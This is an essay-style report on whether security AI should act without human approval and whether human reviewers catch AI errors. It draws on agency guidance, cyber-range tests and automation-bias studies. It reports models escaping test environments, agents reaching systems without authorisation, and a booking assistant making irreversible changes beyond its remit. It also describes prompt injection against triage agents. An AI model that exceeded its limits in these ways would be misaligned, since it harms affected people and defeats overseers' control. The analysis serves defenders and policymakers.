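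The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are most specific about approval in their May 2026 guidance on AI agents in general. They want a person to review or approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data or connections out of the network, or deleting critical records. They also want the system to hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a human reviews and approves it. They say that no agent should carry out a high-impact action by itself, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For the highest-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval.

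One of their scenarios shows why logs get extra protection. A firm gives an agent broad access to install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, erasing the evidence of what else the employee did. Requiring approval for log deletion would have stopped this, even if nobody had foreseen that particular request.

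"Network egress", the agencies' term for outgoing traffic, is harder to apply. An AI system that sorts phishing reports may need to open a link to see where it leads, which sends traffic out of the network. Approving each link would bring back much of the work the firm bought the system to remove. The firm could instead open links only from an isolated machine that holds nothing of value. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 similarly recommends running higher-risk agents in sandboxes, blocking their connections by default where possible and listing the exceptions in advance. It also recommends making named people responsible for the agents and having a way to halt them at once, if necessary by cutting their connection to the underlying model.

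The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed the subject again on 24 July, after models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the solution to the test, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. The directorate still called AI agents a potentially "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting them. It asked organisations to require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and said oversight is particularly critical when an action may affect sensitive information, operational systems or important business processes. It also said staff should be able to review what an agent did, interrupt it and, where necessary, reverse the result.

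The two documents differ in how much they expect agents to do. In May the agencies wrote that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, although they also described how to increase an agent's independence in phases. In July the directorate described low-risk tasks as a starting point, with more autonomy to follow as confidence grows. Locking a payroll account is not a low-risk, non-sensitive task, so a firm that took the May sentence literally would not let an agent do it. A firm that followed the July statement could work up to allowing it in stages, perhaps beginning with an approval step.

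Even then, the agent would lack the access to the whole network that Schneier thought responders needed, because the agencies tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. An agent would need such access to follow an intruder from system to system, as a responder does. Under this guidance, agents can help with a response, but it is difficult to see how one could run it.

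### Where the comparison with automation strains

Firewalls and scripts follow rules that someone wrote, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, so calling it automation may be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, but they list many of the differences in the same document. Several of these differences weaken the six commitments.

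Defining the task is harder because an agent can follow the wording of its instructions but miss their purpose. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Tests are less informative, since an agent may respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions and may change its behaviour during an evaluation. The 4% that the manufacturing firm measured before launch would mean less for an agent than for a fixed filter. Logs are longer and harder to interpret, and when several agents have contributed to a mistake, the records may not show which one caused it. Actions are harder to undo if other agents have already relied on them.

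AI agents also give attackers an opening at every step of the OODA loop, Barath Raghavan and Schneier argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). Attackers can plant instructions in what the agent observes, corrupt the training data it uses to orient itself, manipulate how it decides, and hijack the tools it uses to act. Boyd's pilots won by being faster, but speed does not help an agent if the adversary is supplying its observations, and it leaves less time to check them. Raghavan and Schneier say an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of the three at once.

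Phishing triage is an awkward example for the automation view because the attacker wrote the text that the system has to read. A message may contain a hidden instruction to classify it as harmless. The agencies warn of a worse case, in which an email causes a monitoring agent to download malicious software. This technique, known as prompt injection, works because a language model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the material it should only examine. Raghavan and Schneier think it may be impossible to prevent in today's models.

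Attackers exploit fixed rules too. If a firm locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone can lock out the payroll department by deliberately entering wrong ones. But that damage is easy to foresee because the rule can only do one thing, whereas the damage an agent can do depends on everything it has permission to access.

The firm can treat the triage system as automation, even though the agent inside it may be unpredictable, if it sets the limits in ordinary software outside the model, where text in an email cannot change them. If the system can only close a report or quarantine a message, an injected instruction can at worst cause a wrong label or a wrongly quarantined invoice. But this restriction gives up much of what an agent is for, because a system with only those two actions cannot investigate where else the attacker has been.

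In Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Schneier instead compare agents with more freedom to employees. They think the principles of managing people apply surprisingly well to teams that include AI agents. A manager should give an agent a clear objective, say what output she expects, set boundaries and measure its performance, much as she would with a new employee. They would leave work that needs context and judgement to experienced humans, and give AI the work that needs speed or scale. The agencies make a similar comparison when they warn that a compromised agent can become an insider threat, a term security teams normally use for employees.

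The staff comparison better explains why an agent needs continuing supervision after it has passed its tests. But it is less suited to assigning responsibility, because a firm can't discipline an agent as it can an employee. If managers come to speak of agents as colleagues, they may also find it easier to blame the agent for mistakes. The automation view is safer for deciding who is responsible for an agent, because a firm isn't allowed to shift blame onto its machinery. This holds even where the automation view describes the agent's behaviour badly.

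### A mix without proportions

The formula also doesn't specify how much of each element a firm needs. A security operations centre with twenty analysts and a simple alert filter combines people, process and technology, but so does one with two analysts and an AI system that locks accounts without an analyst's approval. SC Media's *Can a 60 year old framework still improve cyber efficiency* attributes the formula's survival to its flexibility, but that flexibility means neither firm can use it to decide whether an analyst should approve a lock first.

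People who use the formula draw different conclusions from it. In *Stop Trying To Take Humans Out Of Security Operations*, an analyst at the research company Forrester tells vendors to support security teams with people, process and technology, and objects to advertising that promises autonomous protection. Dan Jones, the Tanium adviser who wrote the article in teiss, also argues for keeping people in the loop, but he wants software to install updates automatically, within limits that suit each company's appetite for risk, with people stepping in only to pause or override it. By Baum and Laux's test, those people are on the loop rather than in it. His proposal may well be sensible for updates, but the formula doesn't specify how much to rely on people or technology, so he had to choose that balance himself.

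Most of those who promote the formula have something to sell. Tanium sells software that manages and updates companies' computers, and Jones supports his case with a report that Tanium helped to produce, *The Interconnection between People, Process and Technology*. The report draws on the views of almost two dozen senior decision-makers, which are worth hearing but don't test whether the formula works. The Forrester analyst was announcing her own forthcoming research. Schneier founded one security company in the year he began promoting the formula, and his 2017 essay mentions another, Resilient Systems, which made a tool for human incident responders. The December 2025 principles acknowledge contributions from security vendors, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

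The argument may still be right, and companies that advertise fully automatic response have an equally plain interest in the opposite view. But a buyer learns little from hearing a vendor use the phrase. In 2014 Schneier described much of the security industry as a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and so choose by price. He expected incident response to escape this because people were so central to it that buyers would soon notice which products helped them. With AI triage the difference may be harder to notice, because a tool that wrongly closes two reports a week looks the same on screen as one that wrongly closes ten. The manufacturing firm would learn more by asking each vendor to run its tool on the 500 old phishing emails and to say who will answer the phone if the tool quarantines the payroll.

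## The case for letting security AI act without waiting for people

Some security practitioners think the formula of people, process and technology gives people too much of the work. They would let software stop an attack as soon as it detects one, and have people decide beforehand what the software may do.

### Slow people and unreliable policies

The argument is older than today's AI. In January 2013 Schneier quoted a blogger, a self-described pioneer in process and human factors, who wanted to drop the formula of "people, process and technology". The blogger wrote that networks had become so large and changeable that they could "no longer be policed by humans and procedures". He thought companies relied far too much on policy and people, "neither of which are reliable", and that the formula had become an excuse for neglecting automation.

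The complaint that people are slow is separate from the complaint that they are unreliable. Training and better procedures can make people more reliable, but even an analyst who never makes a mistake needs time to wake up, open her laptop and read the alert.

Schneier's response began "He's right." He wrote that people and process work on human timescales, so the more of their work a firm can automate, the better. He still thought them important for strategy and sometimes for tactics. He also thought that understanding an attack sometimes takes human intelligence, and that as long as it does, automated attacks will sometimes have the advantage. On this view, needing a human responder is a weakness that a firm accepts because it has no alternative.

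In the comments, a reader named Marco Morana gave the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. He argued that if people have to write new filtering rules during the flood, they will be too late. Another reader objected that people must first define what such an attack looks like and which response is appropriate. Both can be right if people set those limits months in advance. A third reader, Tom Keogh, described how work might move toward automation. Skilled staff deal with a new problem and document what they did, others turn it into a repeatable task, and the firm then automates it.

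### The human failures behind Cranor's advice

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), Cranor made the complaint about unreliability more systematic. She treats a security task as a response to a message, such as a warning on a screen. The person has to notice the message, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it, know what to do about it, and remember this when needed. They also have to believe the message, care enough to act, and be capable of doing what it asks. Even then, they may choose a plan that cannot work, forget a step, or press the wrong button.

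Small chances of failure add up over many stages. If someone completes each of eight stages 95% of the time, independently, they complete the whole task only 66% of the time. Real stages overlap, and Cranor deliberately defines the relations between them only loosely, but the calculation shows why good performance at each stage may not be enough.

Many people failed at the first stage. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites did not look for the lock icon that indicated a secure connection. People also get used to warnings they see often, and false alarms make them less likely to take later ones seriously. In a 2006 survey, security managers attributed about 60% of breaches to human error, up from 47% the year before, although managers may be quick to blame users.

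Antivirus software is an example of the automation Cranor recommended. Early programs asked the user what to do about each virus. By 2008, many programs repaired or quarantined infected files by default, so they no longer depended on users who had no useful knowledge to contribute.

Her procedure has designers first list every point at which security depends on a person. They then look for points that software could take over, and work on supporting people only at those that remain. If people still fail too often, the designers reconsider automation, including software they had rejected as imperfect, because the people may have turned out to be worse. That last step matters most for a firm buying AI, which should compare an account-locking tool that makes mistakes with the tired analyst who would otherwise do the job, not with an ideal one.

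Cranor was writing mainly about ordinary computer users, and she said the framework still needed validation. Analysts who investigate sign-ins are much less likely to misunderstand an alert, though they can get used to alerts too. Cranor also left to people the tasks that depend on context, such as judging whether an email attachment is suspicious in particular circumstances. Another of her examples was recognising faces in a crowd, which software now does routinely. The advice to automate whenever possible applies to more of the work as software improves.

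### An approval step against a fast attacker

By 2026, speed had become the main argument. An AI agent carrying out an attack can move on to the next computer while the defender's software waits for someone to approve its response.

Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remedy threats at machine speed. He co-founded Sevii, which sells autonomous defence software. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, also thinks AI attacks outrun human defences, but he is more cautious about the remedy. He wants security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before machine-speed decisions outpace human control. Ferguson has worked for Trend Micro and Forescout, which both sell security products. Security companies would profit if customers came to see human review as a danger, so their warnings need independent support.

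Some of that support comes from government. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has drawn up a plan for "machine-speed cyber defence", according to Computer Weekly. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisages AI agents that find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. But his colleague Dave Chismon wrote in September that organisations cannot yet rely on such agents, and that nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, Martin reports.

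In the payroll clerk's case, an automated attacker could use a ten-minute wait for the analyst's approval to search the clerk's mail for passwords and sign in to other accounts. Locking the first account would then no longer keep the attacker out.

The number of requests may be a bigger problem than the delay in any one case. If an analyst needs five minutes for each approval and attack software goes after fifty accounts at once, the last request will wait more than four hours. The firm could hire more analysts, but the attacker can run more copies of the software for much less money.

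Attackers are starting to work this way. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had observed the rise since September, and that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while cutting their costs. The agency also said none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, so many victims might have gained more from installing updates promptly than from faster containment.

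### Breaking into Zero Energy

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has produced some of the clearest evidence that AI can carry out a whole attack. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers. In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

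AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security controls. The designers had put a weak path into earlier ranges for the models to find, but not into this one. Two OpenAI models still broke in without human help in every run they completed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed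 every time.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

The test had no defenders to notice an alert, lock an account or disconnect a computer, so its results don't show how much an attacker gains from a ten-minute wait for approval. In a 15-hour attack, ten minutes may matter very little, unless the wait comes just before the attacker reaches something valuable.

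The results are a better argument against leaving a request unanswered overnight. If the software asks for approval at 2 a.m. and the analyst returns at 8 a.m., an attack as fast as the quickest run would be over by then, and one of median length would be about two-fifths complete. A firm could also plausibly face several attacks at once, since $10,000 would pay for roughly 60 runs at the median price.

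Attack times are also likely to fall. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February it estimated that the length of tasks models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. The previous November, its estimate was eight months, or less than a threefold increase in a year. Longer tasks don't translate directly into faster attacks, but a firm that bases its approval times on this year's attackers should expect to revise them soon.

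### Ability, reliability, knowledge and authority

The Zero Energy results also weaken Schneier's 2017 argument that firms can automate only what they are certain about. Nobody had told the models how to get in, and nobody knew whether it was possible. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. Software can now work through an uncertain technical problem, so his premise no longer holds as a general claim about machines.

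Software shouldn't necessarily respond to incidents on its own. Chismon points out that attackers usually know at once whether they have succeeded, while defenders often do not. A responder also needs to be consistently right, know the organisation, and have the authority to accept a loss.

Reliability matters more in defence than in attack because attackers can try again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of one suite's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the most difficult. On a separate set of narrower tasks, it solved 20 of 22 at least once. Counting a task as solved after one success is reasonable when measuring a tool's use to an attacker. If a tool worked in 39% of independent attempts on a target, three attempts would give an attacker a 77% chance of getting in.

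A defender cannot make up for mistakes with extra attempts, because each wrongful lock shuts someone out. If a large firm's software locks 200 accounts a week and 99% of those locks are correct, it still shuts out two innocent people. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins in 12 runs are less conclusive than they look, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would match that record about once in 20 tries. Cranor's comparison still applies, however, and two wrongful locks a week may be an improvement if the analysts were making five.

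How well the software can take account of the organisation depends partly on which records it can access. If the firm connects it to the leave calendar, it can find out at 2.01 that the clerk is in Portugal, which the night analyst may not know. It can also message the clerk on her phone to check whether the sign-in was hers. Records like these contain much of the context that Schneier thought only people could supply, but they wouldn't include a plan to close a factory that three directors have discussed only in person. And a firm that connects its AI to every useful record gives it the kind of broad access that the security agencies advise against.

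Authority, however, does not come from better software. Stopping the production line costs the firm money whether or not there was an intruder, and someone has to be entitled to accept that cost and answer for it. Chismon sees this as a reason to have a human weigh each action, but the board can also decide in advance. If it agrees that the software may stop the line for up to twenty minutes on strong evidence, it has accepted that loss and can answer for a later stop that nobody individually approved. It cannot accept in advance a loss that nobody foresaw, such as a batch of chemicals ruined because the line stopped halfway through a reaction.

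### When agents exceed their limits

The main objection to unattended security AI is that agents do not always stay within the limits people set. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems without authorization while their developers or others were evaluating their security skills. AISI had a similar problem in one of its own tests in July. Its security monitoring flagged unsanctioned activity by an agent, and staff began reviewing it within minutes.

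These incidents do not show how often a defensive product would misbehave, because the models were being tested on their ability to attack, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters for its tests. But AI developers and a government institute understand these models better than almost any customer does, and they had strong reasons to contain them. A manufacturing firm with two analysts is unlikely to be better at containing an agent with the same ability and freedom.

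Agents also exceed their limits in ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to get its user into a class. It removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The directorate attributed this to goal misalignment and said that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make such behaviour more likely.

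A security agent could do much more harm than that, because it needs the power to lock accounts and disconnect computers.

### Limits in place of approvals

Defenders of autonomy can reply that people stay in charge without approving each action if the AI's limits are set in advance, its permissions are narrow and its actions are reversible. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* accepts much of this. It advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and it suggests that AI could run several response plans at machine speed when incidents happen at the same time, while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

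The same guidance recommends human approval for any "state-changing" action. Locking an account changes its state, but it is also narrow and reversible, and a firm can approve it in advance, so the firm has to choose which recommendation to follow. The NCSC's framework for judging the risk of automation may help, because it combines an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one clerk's account is low-risk on most of these measures, while adding a firewall rule for the whole company is high-risk on several.

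The reply depends on the limits holding. An instruction never to touch the production accounts works only if the model obeys it. Removing the agent's access to those accounts is much safer, because the agent would then have to defeat the firm's access controls to reach them. Yet in Zero Energy two models defeated the controls of a network that specialists had spent months securing. Those models had been told to attack the network, which a defensive agent would not be, but the summer's incidents suggest that a model may also cross a boundary without being asked to. The abilities that make an agent useful against a skilled attacker therefore also make it harder to confine.

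The firm can reduce this risk by dividing the work between a capable model and a simple program. The model investigates with read-only access and passes its findings to the program, which can lock ordinary staff accounts and do nothing else. As in phishing triage, limits outside the model keep the damage small, but they also prevent the AI from chasing an intruder through the network, the kind of response that those who want AI to act without waiting for people seem to promise.

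Reversible actions can also add up to harm that is difficult to reverse. Suppose a faulty update causes the software to lock 900 accounts in a minute. If two analysts work in parallel and each takes three minutes to restore an account, they will need more than 22 hours to restore them all, and the staff may not be paid on time. The firm could cap the software at twenty locks an hour unless a person approves more. This would limit the damage from a faulty update, but an attacker who had taken over thirty accounts could keep using ten of them until someone approved more locks or the hour ended.

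Somebody also has to be available to undo a lock or halt the software. AISI could respond to its agent within minutes because its monitoring worked and a team was there to look. A firm that adopts unattended containment so it can do without a night analyst still needs someone on call overnight in case a clerk is locked out.

The danger of agents exceeding their limits is a weaker argument for approval steps than it seems, because an approval step is itself a limit. An agent that can get around its permissions may be able to get around the approval step too. The incidents are therefore a reason to give agents fewer powers, whether or not people must approve their actions. An approval step can still catch actions that the rules allow but that someone who knew more would reject, if the analyst notices the problem. An example is locking the clerk's account an hour before she has to run the payroll.

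## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

An approval step prevents a mistake only if the person approving notices it. Most research on whether people notice comes from outside security, much of it from medicine. People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, and they catch some of its errors, but they also accept errors they would not have made alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together have, on average, done worse than the AI alone.

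### Cockpits, mammograms and heart traces

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use a simple flight simulator with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that flagged events needing attention. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it didn't flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and the instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

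*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who thought that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. A more recent experiment with radiologists supports the idea that people search less. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. So at least part of the problem was in how they searched, before they made any judgement about the cancer.

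Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

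Those numbers are alarming, but they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. People would also probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. Results from other settings are milder. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in only a quarter of cases, but one patient in ten still received drugs they did not need.

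### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Bauer doubts that regulators can observe whether oversight works, and he cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in support. In that study, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help. Bauer presents this as an example of the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing in practice. The study's other results are much more favorable to both the clinicians and the AI.

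Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans in two rounds 14 days apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. The order of the rounds was random. The researchers used surgical findings as the correct answer for patients who had had surgery, and the judgment of a panel of three senior specialists for the rest.

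With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which cut errors over 8,000 readings from about 1,020 to 290. In 132 of those 290 (45.5%), the clinician had been right alone but gave the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The AI also corrected 833 readings that clinicians had got wrong alone. Automation bias accounted for a large share of the remaining errors partly because the AI had removed so many of the others.

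The published breakdown also makes it possible to work out how the clinicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| AI diagnosis wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |
| All readings | 100% | 87% | 96% |

The clinicians therefore avoided two-thirds of the AI's errors. They would have avoided 77% if they had not seen its answers. But they rarely rejected a correct diagnosis, so the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than the clinicians alone (87%) or the AI alone (91%). By the formula from the benefits office, to improve on an AI that is right 91% of the time, a reviewer must be about 10 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. These clinicians were about 100 times as likely to do so.

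The 45.5% may also overstate automation bias, because people who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong. Some of the 132 changes from right to wrong were probably ordinary inconsistency too.

The AI misled the least specialised clinicians most often, on about 4.5 scans each compared with 1.6 for the experts. Their accuracy also improved the most, from 79% to 95.5%. All 20 participants interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, so an auditor would learn very little by asking reviewers whether they resist automation bias.

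This was a laboratory test of one diagnosis, with no patient present, and two of the researchers worked for a company that makes medical AI. It still weakens the claim that people can't usefully check an AI system, but it supports the narrower claim that seeing the AI's answer makes people worse at judging the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Beating the person and losing to the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever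 of the two was better alone.

Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone because they rejected its advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

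The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Their wider results fit this hypothesis. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

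This is a problem for oversight, because organisations have most reason to use AI where it outperforms their staff. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is similar to an approval step.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the combination, though, because the researchers identify the winner after seeing the results, and luck may have helped it win. An organisation choosing in advance may also not know which will be better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which AI assistance made some readers better and others worse, with no way to predict which.

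Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from less than a tenth of the results, and the studies that measure AI alone may differ from those that don't. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the human audits covered only 30 papers at each step.

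Findings in health care are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

As AI improves, there will be more tasks of the kind where human involvement has tended to make results worse. A test that only compares AI with people doesn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes a human reviewer would catch. Someone who gets most cases wrong alone seems unlikely to catch many of them, but a doctor, for example, may find it easier to spot a flaw in a proposed diagnosis than to produce the right one.

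### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Lawmakers want oversight to make decisions more accurate, but the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers provide that protection. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

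The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some professionals chose alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told this second group which AI they had, warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

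Reviewers were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory, generic one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning did not lead them to cancel out the bias.

Yet Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might expect. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

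Official summaries of the experiment emphasise different halves of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind it, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow advice from either kind of system. The two statements are compatible. If biased advice changes only five decisions in every 100, most overseers are ignoring it most of the time, but in 1,000 close contests between a man and a woman, 50 women still lose the job because of it.

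A test of average accuracy could easily miss this discrimination, or even reward it. On the researchers' data, the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, though they had no separate data to check these figures against. An overseer who always followed the generic, discriminatory model would therefore have scored better than one who always followed the fair model. To find out whether oversight prevents discrimination, a regulator has to compare outcomes for the groups concerned, as this experiment did.

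The experiment has limits as a test of the AI Act. The professionals had only a few euros at stake, and they were taking advice rather than supervising a system that made decisions by default. They had also not been assigned to prevent discrimination. But real employers can create similar incentives. The 13 participants interviewed afterward saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Sterz and colleagues would say that such overseers lack fitting intentions, which a better interface would not give them. The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

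### Losing the skill to check

Experiments that last an afternoon test people who learned their work without AI, so they can't show whether relying on it weakens skills over time. Lisanne Bainbridge, who called some monitoring an impossible task, also argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation weakens the skills its supervisors need. An operator who only watches gets little practice but has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

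Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had been manual operators, and that their successors would lack those skills. She also thought that the best automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to practise. But a manager whose system almost never fails is likely to conclude that its operators need less training.

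*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) offers some evidence that using AI can weaken people's own skills. The study covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% across the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

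A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, because doctors can remove an adenoma before it becomes cancer. But the researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less carefully when there wasn't one, rather than lost the skill of recognising an adenoma. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how in three months. Less careful searching would also fit the radiologists whose eyes skipped the cancers that the AI had not flagged.

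A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover the habit by regularly working without AI, but one who trained with AI from the start may never have learned to search and would need to be taught. The meta-analyses don't show how common either problem is. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills.

### Explanations, training and better-designed work

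Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy, but explanations alone have had disappointing results. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, and still lower than without the AI.

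The 2026 analysis is more encouraging about explanations, which were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The record may be mixed because an explanation tells people why the AI gave an answer, but they also need to learn when such answers are wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that a typical participant did 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

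The human-AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when participants had explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both. The second figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Contrary evidence comes from researchers who want the AI Act to mandate tests of oversight. They report in The Parliament Magazine that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

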